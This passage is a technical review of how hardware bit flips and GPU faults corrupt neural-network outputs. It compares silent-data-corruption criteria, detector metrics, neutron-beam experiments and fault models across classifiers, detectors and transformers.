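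The factor is much smaller in the FP32 single-flip rates from the previous section. For ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, the rates for weight faults are 1.4 to 1.7 times those for activation faults. These ratios are uncertain because Geissler and colleagues usually kept each weight fault in place for 1,000 images and tested only 500 faults.

The format probably explains much of the remaining difference. In FP32, one flip can create a value around 10^38, and a single activation of that size can ruin the output, so corrupting a whole grid does little more harm. Errors in fixed point are smaller, so the number of corrupted values matters more. The Eyeriss results fit this explanation, since flips in the filter memory were 20 to 140 times as harmful as flips in the global buffer for the three larger networks.

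Weight faults also cause much of their damage through activations. In *FT-ClipAct* (2019), random bit flips in stored weights produced unusually large activations at high fault rates. At low fault rates, accuracy hardly changed because many flips missed the critical bits or were masked by the network.

Reagen and colleagues suggest that activations tolerate faults better than weights because the hardware reuses each kernel weight across the whole image. They did not test this intuition. In VGG16, the explanation can apply directly to only 11 percent of the weights, because the other 89 percent belong to fully connected layers. Reuse can still be the main cause if flips in that 11 percent do most of the harm.

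No single factor is likely to fit every layer. Huang and colleagues derive formulas for the average disturbance that one flip causes in a convolutional layer's output. Dividing the formula for weights by the one for activations gives

disturbance from a weight ÷ disturbance from an activation = H ÷ (K × √C)

where H is the width of the grid, K is the width of the kernel and C is the number of output grids. The comparison assumes flips of the same size relative to the values they hit. VGG-16 starts with grids 224 values wide, kernels 3 wide and 64 output grids, so a weight flip there causes about nine times as much disturbance as an activation flip. In its last convolutional layers, with grids 14 wide and 512 output grids, a weight flip causes only about a fifth as much. An average for a whole network therefore depends on which layers receive most of the flips.

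### Detectors, segmentation networks and transformers

The patterns found in older classifiers hold only partly in networks for other tasks. Ruospo and colleagues also tested Tiny YOLO, a small object detector with twelve layers, and only its first convolutional layer was notably more vulnerable than the rest. Faults also produced many more unsafe results on one photograph of several horses than on the other six images. In one case, the faulty network detected a single sheep in that photograph.

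In the U-Net, ReLU still masks many weight faults. If a corrupted weight in the final layer multiplies an activation that ReLU has set to zero, it has no effect unless the bit flip has made the weight an invalid number.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues also removed 99 percent of the U-Net's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller network was less robust to a single bit flip, which they attribute to the loss of spare parameters that could absorb errors. But it needs only about a hundredth of the memory, so if every stored bit is equally likely to flip, it would have fewer corruptions overall unless its corruption rate per flip rose about a hundredfold.

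Transformers replace some or all convolutions with attention, which can combine information from distant parts of the image. Syed and colleagues compared two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, with the convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and SSD. Across three datasets, the transformers were generally more resilient to both single flips and ten flips at once.

In the layer-by-layer tests, the researchers injected faults only into the linear layers of DINO-DETR's attention blocks and the convolutional layers of the other two detectors, so the comparison doesn't cover whole networks. DINO-DETR first processes the image with a convolutional ResNet50, where faults could have a different effect. The researchers' measure also combines silent errors with infinite and invalid values, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a lower SDC rate.

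Normalization might again explain part of the difference. Transformers commonly use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and spread from the current values, so a huge value also increases the spread it is divided by. In this respect, layer normalization is more like LRN than batch normalization. Syed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The study found that a layer's position matters more predictably in transformers than in convolutional detectors. For activation faults, each of the four kinds of linear layer in an attention block had a similar vulnerability across datasets and in both models. For weight faults, the pattern depended on the type of attention. The convolutional detectors showed no clear pattern across layers.

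Capping the values after activation functions works well in convolutional networks but was not enough for the transformers, because an error in a linear layer can spread through the attention step before it reaches a cap. When Syed and colleagues also capped the outputs of the linear layers, the share of faulty detections from activation faults in Lite-DETR fell from 4.5 to 0.5 percent.

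## What counts as a corrupted output?

If the effect of a bit flip reaches the end of a network, it changes at least some of the output numbers. Researchers have to decide which changes count as corruption, and the same injections can give different SDC rates depending on that decision.

Fault-injection studies of ordinary programs typically compare the faulty output with the fault-free one bit by bit. Li and colleagues consider that misleading for a classifier, whose output is a ranked list of classes with scores. In their 16-bit AlexNet, a bit-by-bit comparison would have given a silent data corruption rate about eighteen times as high as counting changes in the ranking.

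### Four criteria for a classifier

Li and colleagues define four criteria instead:

| Criterion | The output is corrupt if |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | the top class differs from the fault-free top class |
| SDC-5 | the top class is not among the fault-free top five |
| SDC-10% | the top score differs from the fault-free top score by more than 10 percent |
| SDC-20% | the top score differs from the fault-free top score by more than 20 percent |

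Suppose the fault-free network gives "truck" a score of 0.80, followed by "bus" and three other vehicles. The criteria would judge these faulty outputs differently:

| Faulty top class and score | SDC-1 | SDC-5 | SDC-10% | SDC-20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 0.70 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bus, 0.78 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bird, 0.99 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SDC-5 rate can't exceed the SDC-1 rate, because a class outside the fault-free top five can't be the fault-free top class. The two score criteria can give a higher or lower rate than SDC-1, because a fault can change either the score or the class without changing the other.

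For the networks with 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues found little difference between the criteria. When a fault changed the top class, the new winner usually came from outside the fault-free top five, and its score usually differed by more than 20 percent. (NiN has no final step that produces confidence scores, so they could apply only SDC-1 and SDC-5 to it.)

For ConvNet, which has ten classes, the four rates differed considerably. SDC-5 depends on the number of classes. If a fault replaced the correct winner with a random other class, the new winner would be one of the four runners-up 4 times in 999 with 1,000 classes, but 4 times in 9 with ten. SDC-5 would then miss 0.4 percent of the changed answers in the larger networks and 44 percent in ConvNet. Real errors are probably more likely to produce classes that already had high scores, which would make SDC-5 miss even more.

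The criteria based on confidence scores gave higher rates for ConvNet than for the other networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to ConvNet's small number of classes, which makes its confidence scores more sensitive. ConvNet's rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the criterion is stated. The high ConvNet rates in the previous section all count changes in the top class.

Chen and colleagues also report a top-five rate, but they count a corruption when the correct class drops out of the faulty network's top five. If "bird" wins and the correct class, "truck", comes second, the output is corrupted under SDC-5 but not under the Ranger criterion. The reverse holds if "bus" wins and "truck" falls to seventh place. In the three ImageNet networks of the Ranger study, 86 to 94 percent of the flips that changed the top class also pushed the correct class out of the top five. This supports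 the observation that, with 1,000 classes, a harmful flip usually disrupts the ranking thoroughly.

Studies can also use the same name for different measures. Ruospo and colleagues label their unsafe faults "SDC-1", but they include faults that leave the top class unchanged and shift its score by more than 5 percent. They call a fault "safe" if it changes the output by less than that, and "masked" only if it doesn't change the output at all. For the same runs, their unsafe share is therefore at least as high as the SDC-1 rate of Li and colleagues.

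### How far may a steering angle drift?

A steering network outputs an angle, so there is no class to change. Chen and colleagues count a corruption when the angle is wrong by more than a chosen limit, and they report the rates for four limits:

| Allowed error | Dave | Dave with Ranger | Comma.ai | Comma.ai with Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 23.68% | 9.78% | 27.70% | 1.68% |
| 30° | 21.93% | 8.55% | 25.88% | 0.26% |
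| 60° | 20.07% | 7.07% | 24.13% | 0.01% |
| 120° | 16.02% | 4.01% | 22.20% | 0.00% |

These are presumably steering-wheel angles, since a car's front wheels can't turn by 120 degrees.

Without protection, raising the error limit from 15 to 120 degrees lowers Dave's corruption rate by about a third and Comma.ai's by a fifth. Most flips that change the steering angle by more than 15 degrees therefore change it by more than 120, which fits the finding that harmful flips tend to create very large values.

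The limit has a stronger effect on how well Ranger appears to work. With a 15-degree limit, Ranger reduces Comma.ai's rate by a factor of about 16. At 60 degrees, the factor is more than 2,000, because Ranger turns nearly all the large errors into small ones. For Dave, the factor rises only from 2.4 at 15 degrees to 4.0 at 120 degrees.

The smallest of the four limits is 15 degrees, so a fault that changes the steering angle by 10 degrees counts as masked. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how accurate the network is without faults. Dave's fault-free angle is wrong by 3.15 degrees on average and Comma.ai's by 12.64 degrees, so a 15-degree limit is nearly five times Dave's ordinary error but only slightly above Comma.ai's.

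### Counting images with changed detections

A detector's output is a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A fault can add, remove or move boxes, or change their classes, and it may affect only one object in the image.

For Tiny YOLO, Ruospo and colleagues call a fault unsafe if it changes the number of detected objects, changes their labels, or shifts the location of the top-ranked object by more than 5 percent. Researchers who test detectors in neutron beams similarly separate tolerable from critical corruption.

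Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, propose a measure called IVMOD, short for Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection. It gives the share of images in which a fault changes the number of detection errors. For each image, the calculation has three steps:

1. Match the predicted boxes with the objects that people have labelled in the image. A match requires the same class and enough overlap: the area that the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area they cover together.
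2. Count the false positives, which are boxes without a matching object, and the false negatives, which are objects without a matching box.
3. Compare both counts with those from the fault-free run. If either differs, the fault has corrupted the image.

Qutub and colleagues treat runs with infinite or invalid values as detected errors. For N runs, the two rates are:

IVMOD_SDC = runs with a changed count and no infinite or invalid value ÷ N

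IVMOD_DUE = runs with an infinite or invalid value ÷ N

The study tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on up to three datasets: CoCo (everyday photographs), Kitti and Lyft (both driving scenes). It used 1,000 images from each dataset. The faults were 50,000 random single-bit flips, injected only into convolutional layers with FP32 numbers, with activations and weights tested separately.

Activation faults silently corrupted the output for 0.4 to 1.8 percent of the images, and weight faults did so for 1.5 to 4.2 percent. Detected errors were rare except in YOLOv3, where about 0.9 percent of the activation faults produced infinite or invalid values.

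The highest rate, 4.2 percent, is above the limit of 3.1 percent that would apply if only one of the 32 bits could do harm, so other bits must contribute in at least one of the tested combinations. Qutub and colleagues found that flips in lower exponent bits can make a detector miss objects. The criterion makes such effects easier to notice, because one lost object among many is enough to count the whole image as corrupt.

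By the same rule, an image with one extra box counts as much as an image with hundreds. Qutub and colleagues therefore measured the severity of the corruption separately. These are averages over the images that activation faults corrupted:

| Detector and dataset | Extra false boxes | Correct detections lost | Image area under false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, CoCo | 333 | 42.2% | 36.8% |
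| YOLOv3, Kitti | 36 | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 46.6% | 59.8% |
| RetinaNet, CoCo | 33 | 16.1% | 0.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, CoCo | 0 | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, Kitti | 0 | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The number of false boxes poorly predicts how much of the scene they block. YOLOv3 produced about a ninth as many false boxes on Kitti as on CoCo, but the boxes on Kitti covered a much larger part of the image. A car relying on that output could detect no free space on the road. Faster R-CNN rarely produced false boxes but missed a quarter to a third of the objects it would otherwise have detected.

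IVMOD can also miss a change because it compares counts rather than individual objects. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian but misses a cyclist in the fault-free run, and a fault makes it find the cyclist but miss the pedestrian. Both runs have one false negative, so the formula counts no corruption. It also doesn't count a box that moves slightly but still overlaps its object enough to match it.

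### Why average precision can mislead

The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. To calculate AP, the software pools the predicted boxes of one class from all images, sorts them by confidence, and goes down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes. AP50 requires an overlap of at least one half between a predicted box and the real object's box.

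A small example shows how AP and an image-level rate can disagree. Suppose 100 images each contain one car, and the detector finds every car with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and makes no mistakes. Its AP is 100 percent. Now consider three possible effects of faults:

| Effect | Images corrupted | AP |
|---|---|---|
| One image gains 100 false boxes with confidence 0.99 | 1% | 50% |
| Ten images gain 10 false boxes each with confidence 0.10 | 10% | 100% |
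| Ten images lose their only car | 10% | 90% |

The 100 confident false boxes come before every real car in the sorted list. After the last car, only 100 of the 200 boxes are correct, so precision never rises above 50 percent. The 100 low-confidence false boxes instead come after every car, when the detector has already reached full recall at full precision. They therefore don't lower AP, even though they affect ten times as many images.

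Qutub and colleagues saw both kinds of disagreement. Weight faults cut YOLOv3's AP50 on Kitti from 89.4 to 34.4 percent, although only 3.2 percent of the 1,000 images were corrupt. The corrupted images had an average of 59 extra false boxes each, or roughly 1,900 in total. Boxes in these images had an average confidence close to 1, compared with 0.52 in the fault-free runs, so the false boxes ranked above real detections. AP also gives every class the same weight, so a few false boxes in a rare class can lower the average noticeably.

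The experiment injected a fault into every run, and the damage to a few images lowered the score for the whole set. An AP of 34.4 percent therefore doesn't describe how a car's detector would perform after one temporary fault.

Activation faults changed Faster R-CNN's average precision on Kitti by less than 0.1 percent, but 0.7 percent of the images suffered silent corruption and lost a third of their correct detections on average. If those images contained a typical number of objects, the faults removed about 0.2 percent of all correct detections. A loss that small hardly affects a score that covers the whole dataset, but it matters if one of the missing objects is a pedestrian in front of the car.

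Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, at the same Intel laboratory, later used a one-sided version of IVMOD in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023). It counted a corruption only if the number of false positives or false negatives increased. With 100 random injections for each of 100 images, they found SDC rates of about 1 to 3 percent for memory faults across three detectors (YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet) and two classifiers (ResNet50 and AlexNet). For the classifiers, they counted changes in the top class. These rates are close to the 2022 range, but the two studies tested different sets of networks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the one-sided rule lowers the rate.

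### Accuracy after a fault

Some researchers report a network's accuracy under faults instead of an SDC rate. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, call this measure Resiliency Accuracy and define it as a weighted average:

Resiliency Accuracy = sum over all fault locations of (probability that the fault hits the location × accuracy with a fault there)

The weights used in the average matter because some values stay in the hardware much longer than others. In two small networks on the accelerator NVDLA, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to receive a fault than values in earlier layers, which take longer to run. An average that treats all values as equally likely targets would give the last layer far too much influence.

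Tyagi and colleagues contrast their measure, Resiliency Accuracy, with the SDC rate, which they describe as showing how often a device fails. But an SDC rate from fault injection, like Resiliency Accuracy, assumes that a fault has occurred. The more important difference is that Resiliency Accuracy compares the output with the true label and includes faults in control circuits that make the accelerator crash. A low value can therefore come from failures that are not silent.

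Average accuracy also can't show whether many faults each did a little damage or a few did a lot. Suppose 1,000 different weight faults reduce a classifier's average accuracy from 80 to 79 percent. Each fault might have lowered accuracy by one percentage point. At the other extreme, 12 faults might have made every answer wrong and a thirteenth might have cut accuracy to 40 percent, while the other 987 did nothing.

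### Vulnerable parameters are not vulnerable flips

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied what an attacker could achieve by flipping one bit of a stored parameter. They call a parameter vulnerable if it has at least one bit whose flip lowers the network's accuracy by more than 10 percent of its original value, so a network with 80 percent accuracy would have to fall below 72 percent.

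Across the 19 classifiers tested, 40 to 99 percent of the parameters were vulnerable, meaning that they had at least one harmful bit. These figures can be much higher than SDC rates because they count parameters rather than flips. A 32-bit parameter with one harmful bit counts as vulnerable, but a random flip in it has only a 1 in 32 chance of doing harm.

Hong and colleagues make this conversion for VGG16 on ImageNet. About 42.1 percent of its parameters were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit. Dividing by 32 gives a chance of about 1.32 percent that a random flip causes the damage, if no other bit is harmful. The same calculation for two other networks brings the results close to the FP32 rates for weight faults that Geissler and colleagues measured in 2021:

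| Network | Vulnerable parameters | Divided by 32 | SDC rate for weight faults (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| VGG16 | 42.1% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| ResNet50 | 47.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The remaining gap may exist because a flip that changes the answer for 5 percent of the images adds to an SDC rate, but reduces accuracy too little for the parameter to count as vulnerable.

Testing every bit of VGG16 on ImageNet would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet networks Hong and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit, sampled 20,000 parameters at a time and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images. For the eight small digit classifiers, they flipped every bit and found similar shares, mostly between 45 and 51 percent.

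The share of vulnerable weights is often close to half because ReLU usually masks a bit flip that makes a negative weight enormous, but not one that makes a positive weight enormous. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one digit classifier rose from 50 to 99 percent. In an AlexNet with activations capped at 6, the share was 3 percent, compared with 47 percent without the cap.

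### Fault-free output or true label?

Most SDC rates are based on comparing the faulty output with the fault-free output, while accuracy is based on comparing it with the true label. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) used true labels for one set of experiments on German traffic signs. For ImageNet's test images, it compared the predictions with those of the fault-free network because the true labels are not public.

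The two comparisons give different results because networks make mistakes without faults. A fault can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a correct one, or a wrong answer into a different wrong one. As shares of all runs, these changes add up as follows:

SDC rate = correct to wrong + wrong to correct + wrong to another wrong

loss of accuracy = correct to wrong − wrong to correct

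Suppose researchers inject one fault into each of 1,000 runs, and the fault-free network would have been right in 800 of them. The faults turn 16 correct answers into wrong ones, repair 2 wrong answers and replace 5 wrong answers with other wrong answers. The same runs then give three different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, all images | 23 ÷ 1,000 | 2.3% |
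| Changed answers, correctly classified images only | 16 ÷ 800 | 2.0% |
| Loss of accuracy | (16 − 2) ÷ 1,000 | 1.4 percentage points |

The Ranger study corresponds to the second row, because Chen and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly. This choice excludes repairs and the network's own mistakes from the result. It may also lower the rate, because the leading classes often have similar scores when a network misclassifies an image, and a fault can then probably change the answer more easily. In the example, the rate is 2.0 percent for the correctly classified images and 3.5 percent for the others.

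Researchers also disagree about whether a fault that corrects one of the network's errors should count as corruption. Qutub and colleagues compare the faulty run's error counts with those of the fault-free run, so they classify a fault that removes a false box as silent corruption. The one-sided rule of 2023 excludes such a fault unless it also creates a new error.

Counting repairs, where a fault turns a wrong output into a correct one, makes sense if the aim is to measure how often hardware faults change the output, since the hardware has malfunctioned either way. Excluding them makes more sense if the aim is to estimate harm. Accuracy loss subtracts repairs from new errors, which is harder to justify for safety because correctly recognising a pedestrian in one image doesn't make up for missing one in another.

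### Which wrong answers are dangerous?

Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, ask which changed outputs would endanger a self-driving car. They sort the classes into groups that call for a similar reaction, such as people, large animals and four-wheeled vehicles. Mistaking a truck for an SUV is harmless by this criterion because the self-driving car would brake for either. Mistaking a boy for a car or a flower is safety-critical, but mistaking a flower for a boy is not, because it would only make the vehicle too cautious.

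Rahman and colleagues injected 3,000 faults and included images that the network misclassified on healthy hardware. They compared the answers from faulty runs with the fault-free answers, and the network's ordinary mistakes with the true labels. Misclassifications from hardware faults were up to four times as likely to be safety-critical as ordinary ones. They had expected this, because a network without faults tends to confuse similar things, such as a cat and a dog, whereas a bit flip can change the numbers drastically.

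Their safety-critical probability is a share of misclassifications, not of injected faults. If 2 percent of injected faults change the class and 40 percent of those changes are safety-critical, then 0.8 percent of injected faults cause a safety-critical misclassification.

The result also depends on judgements about driving. Qutub and colleagues regard false objects as potentially hazardous, whereas Rahman and colleagues don't count an overcautious reaction as safety-critical. It also matters how the classes are grouped. In one version, Rahman and colleagues keep two-wheelers and four-wheelers apart, so mistaking a motorcycle for a truck is safety-critical. In another, they group all road vehicles together, so the same mistake doesn't count.

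## Do single bit flips resemble real hardware faults?

A single bit flip is a good model of a particle strike in a memory cell, but a fault in a chip's arithmetic or control circuits often corrupts many bits or many numbers at once. In tests with the detector YOLOv3 on a graphics processor (GPU), a mix of fault types caused silent corruption about nine times as often as single flips did in FP32 and three times as often in FP16. The size of this gap on real hardware depends on which wrong values the faults produce, and the studies disagree about that.

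### Why researchers flip one bit

A memory cell stores one bit, so a particle that upsets the cell changes one bit of the stored number. In *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* (2021), Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues accept flips of one or two bits as an accurate model for caches and registers, but add that manufacturers can easily protect these parts with error correction. The model therefore fits best in the parts where error correction, when present, already removes the fault. It remains realistic for weights in unprotected memory.

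Single flips are also simple to study and take little compute to test. A 32-bit number has more than four billion possible wrong values, but only 32 of them come from a single flip, so researchers can test every one. Two teams that each flip one random bit also know they have injected the same kind of fault. For more complex faults, researchers have to decide how many bits to change, in which values and how often, and manufacturers rarely publish the data needed to justify those choices.

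The dispute is mostly about where the single flip occurs. Most software tools flip one bit in a number that the program can access, which assumes that the fault has not spread before reaching that number. He et al. also start from one flipped bit, but in a storage element of the circuit, from which the error can spread to many outputs.

### What a fault in the logic does to the numbers

In some of their tests for *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018) paused a pedestrian-detection program and overwrote one of its variables with a random value instead of flipping a single bit. They reasoned that a hardware error passes through other operations before it reaches a variable, and by then it may have changed more than one bit.

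The 2021 simulations tested this idea on a GPU described at register-transfer level. The researchers injected more than 1.5 million faults while the simulated GPU executed common instructions. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads all carry out the same instruction on different data. The number of threads with a wrong result depended on which part the fault hit:

| Faulty part | Corrupted threads per warp, on average |
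|---|---|
| Integer and floating-point arithmetic units | 1 |
| Units for sines and exponentials, shared between threads | 8 |
| Pipeline registers | 18 |
| Scheduler, which manages the warps | 28 |

In the large majority of cases, the wrong result differed from the correct one in about 24 bits, so even a fault that affects one thread usually does not resemble a single bit flip. The researchers expect the arithmetic units to cause most silent corruption, because these units are large and faults in them often reach the result. If so, the typical silent error would be one number with many wrong bits. Scheduler faults would be rarer but would affect more numbers.

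In tests on six scientific programs and two vision networks, LeNet and YOLOv3, single bit flips underestimated the error rate by 18 percent on average and 48 percent at most, compared with errors from a simulated GPU. Even the largest gap is less than a factor of two. The simulated GPU follows G80, an old NVIDIA design, because it was the only GPU with a public model at this level of detail. A newer GPU may spread faults differently.

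### GPUs in a neutron beam

In 2022, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues studied this question on real hardware by exposing GPUs to neutron beams at two facilities, one in Britain and one in the United States. The beams deliver about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, about a billion times the natural rate at sea level.

Such a beam could easily cause two faults in the same run, which would almost never happen in normal use. The researchers therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. They tested each network for at least 24 hours, not counting restarts. Monitoring software restarted any program that stopped responding, and a remote switch cut the power if the whole computer hung.

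They ran YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and a ResNet on a Tesla K40, and YOLOv3 on the newer Tesla V100. They wanted to test only the processor, and on the K40 they could aim a beam two centimetres wide to miss the main memory beside it. On the V100 the memory sits too close to the processor, so they tested that GPU only with error correction switched on.

They divide silent corruption into two classes. A tolerable SDC changes the numbers in the network's last layer but leaves the class or the detected objects as they were. A critical SDC changes the class or the detections, for example by adding an object or losing one. For the detectors, these were the shares of all silent corruptions that were critical:

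| Detector | GPU and format | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40, FP32 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40, FP32 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3 | V100, FP16 | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3 | V100, FP32 | Not tested | 27% |

A beam experiment can't count masked faults, so none of these figures is an SDC rate as fault-injection studies define it. Crashes and hangs outnumbered silent corruptions in every configuration, but they rarely occur in single-flip studies that corrupt only a network's numbers.

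### Why error correction removed mostly tolerable errors

Turning on error correction made the remaining silent corruptions far more likely to be critical. How much it reduced their number is less clear, because two accounts of the same experiments differ by one word. The 2022 article reports that the SDC rate with error correction was 21 percent "less" than the rate without it for YOLOv1, and 13.6 percent less for Faster R-CNN. An earlier conference summary, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), reports that the rate with error correction was 21 percent of the rate without it for YOLOv1, and 13.6 percent for Faster R-CNN.

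The critical shares help to decide between the two. For every 100 silent corruptions without error correction, the two versions imply these numbers with it:

| | Without error correction | With it, conference summary | With it, article |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1, tolerable | 92 | 8 | 31 |
| YOLOv1, critical | 8 | 13 | 48 |
| Faster R-CNN, tolerable | 95 | 10 | 65 |
| Faster R-CNN, critical | 5 | 3 | 22 |

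The conference version's wording is almost certainly correct. The article's wording would mean that error correction made critical errors four to six times as frequent, and it is hard to see how it could. In the conference version, tolerable errors fall roughly tenfold and critical errors hardly change, which matches both papers' conclusion. The rise from 8 to 13 for YOLOv1 may be chance.

The shape of the errors explains this. Matrix multiplications make up between 70 and 86 percent of the operations in these networks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put GPUs that ran only matrix multiplications in the neutron beam and checked where the results were wrong. Sometimes a single number was wrong, but in most cases one neutron had corrupted several numbers, in a line, a rectangular block or a random pattern.

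Bit flips in registers and caches produce single wrong numbers or lines of them, and error correction repairs these flips. Blocks of wrong numbers come from faults in how threads share work. The GPU cuts large matrices into tiles and splits the work on each tile among many threads. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong place, or if some threads don't wait for the others, a whole part of the result can be wrong. Error correction can't catch these errors because the numbers are already wrong when they reach memory, so their check bits match.

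A network is more likely to mask an isolated wrong number than a block of them, so error correction mainly removes errors that would have done little harm anyway. In the K40 tests, it also raised the rate of detected errors by up to 30 percent, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it can't repair.

### Four fault models on YOLOv3

To find out which injected faults reproduce the beam results, the researchers extended the NVBitFI tool, which corrupts the results of GPU instructions. They compared four fault models on YOLOv3, with 2,000 injections for each model in each number format:

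| Injected fault | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flipped in one result | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| One result set to zero in every thread of a warp | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| One result replaced by a random value | 39.0%* | 26.9%* |
| One result replaced by a random value in every thread of a warp | 50.1%* | 45.7%* |
| All four models combined | 25.7% | 27.6% |

*Critical SDC only. The other figures include tolerable SDC.

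The rate for single flips in FP32 is just below 3.1 percent, or 1 in 32, which is the maximum if only one of the 32 bits is harmful. That bit is the top exponent bit, which is usually 0. A random single flip sets it to 1 once in 32 times, while a random 32-bit value has a 1 there half the time. Random values should therefore cause harm about 16 times as often as single flips, and the factor in the table is about 13.

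Spreading the fault over more threads made much less difference. In FP32, random values in every thread of a warp raised the figure only from 39.0 to 50.1 percent. Zeros in a whole warp were barely worse than one flipped bit in one thread. Very large wrong values thus caused most of the damage in this experiment.

He et al. found a similar dependence on error size in three FP16 classifiers. When a fault changed a single output of a layer by more than 100, the network's final answer was wrong more than 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for smaller changes. The number of wrong values does matter once it is large enough. When about a tenth of a layer's outputs were wrong, the final answer was correct only about 15 percent of the time. A warp covers only 32 threads, far fewer than a tenth of the outputs in a typical layer.

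### Does the mix match the beam?

Injected combined faults caused critical SDC 8.66 times as often as injected single flips in FP32 and 3.53 times as often in FP16. The beam data served only as a check on the mix of faults. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that the combined faults and the beam produced very similar percentages of critical SDC.

That check is valid only if both sets of percentages have the same denominator. The beam percentages, 27 in FP32 and 21 in FP16, are shares of silent corruptions. For the combined faults, the article gives the critical percentages as 46 and 47 percent below those for random values in a whole warp. They work out at 27.1 percent in FP32 and 24.2 percent in FP16, which is close to the beam results, but the article doesn't make clear whether these are shares of silent corruptions or of injected faults.

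If the critical percentages are shares of injected faults, they can't exceed the total SDC rate. The FP32 figure of 27.1 percent is slightly above the total of 25.7 percent, so at least one of the two would have to be slightly wrong. Nearly every silent corruption from the mix would also be critical, compared with about a quarter in the beam. The mix would then be much too severe, and its agreement with the beam would be a coincidence, because the matching percentages would measure different things.

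If the critical percentages are shares of silent corruptions, the comparison with the beam is fair, but the factor of 8.66 would then measure how much more often a silent corruption is critical under the mix than under single flips. The gap per injected fault would be even larger, because the mix also causes more silent corruptions. In FP32, the critical percentages are nearly equal to the SDC rates, both for single flips (3.1 and 2.9 percent) and for the mix. This suggests that the percentages are shares of injected faults, though the published numbers aren't enough to be certain.

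The researchers injected faults only into frames in which the beam had already caused critical SDC, because testing every frame from the beam experiments would have taken too long. Objects in those frames may be unusually easy to lose, which could raise the rates for all four fault models above what ordinary frames would give. The ratio between the models is less affected, since the researchers used the same frames for all four.

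The mix itself is the third weakness. The four models come from circuit simulations, but the article gives no evidence that they occur in nature in the proportions of the mix. If the combined figure gives each model the same weight, the two random-value models must have an average SDC rate of about 48 percent in FP32. Suppose instead that 70 percent of real faults were single flips and 10 percent belonged to each of the other models:

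0.7 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 48 = 12.0 percent

Single flips would then underestimate the SDC rate by a factor of about four instead of nine. The 2021 simulations suggest an even smaller gap. In those, the same research group drew the size of each injected error from its circuit simulations, whereas a random value has a 50% chance of being enormous.

A single bit flip is still not a good general model of GPU faults. In the beam tests of matrix multiplication, a neutron usually corrupted more than one number, and flipping a single bit in one result did not reproduce that pattern. There is less support for the claim that the particular mix gives the true rate.

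### What simulated gates show

The most detailed data on wrong values in a modern GPU come from Tung and colleagues, who simulated permanent faults in 2026. They used the gate-level design of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two of its processing blocks, and ran 63 small test programs over more than three million simulator hours. The programs perform additions, multiplications and matrix multiplications, and none is a neural network.

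The 25,000 silent corruptions contained about 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per fault. The wrong values fell into three groups:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero instead of the correct number | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinite or invalid | 1.01% |

Single-bit flips made up less than 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers, and so less than a fifth of all wrong values. The errors also followed a spatial pattern, recurring at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth position within a warp, depending on the faulty part. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted between 20 and 75 percent of a processing block's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less.

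These results suggest that neither single flips nor random values represent real faults well. Every bit in a random value is equally likely to be wrong, but in the simulated GPU the flip rate fell from the lowest bits to the highest, and the exponent was least affected. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. Half of the wrong values were zeros, an error that YOLOv3 tolerated nearly as well as single flips. A fault mix based on these proportions would probably do less harm per wrong value than the one in the 2022 experiments, though it would corrupt many more values.

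The numbers may not carry over to soft errors. A permanent fault acts every time the program uses the broken part, not just once like a particle strike, and this repetition must account for some of the 24,000 wrong values per fault. Tung and colleagues accept memory bit flips as an abstraction of temporary faults and argue for a different model only for permanent ones. The zeros are common because a faulty control circuit can skip a calculation, which leaves the initial zeros in the output memory. This may partly reflect the test set-up, since the same fault might leave old activations there in a network that reuses its memory.

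The 2026 paper includes a template for injecting faults with these proportions in software. Applying it to a vision network would show how much the silent data corruption rate for single bit flips differs from the rate for permanent GPU faults.

### Why extra flips hardly matter in ordinary programs

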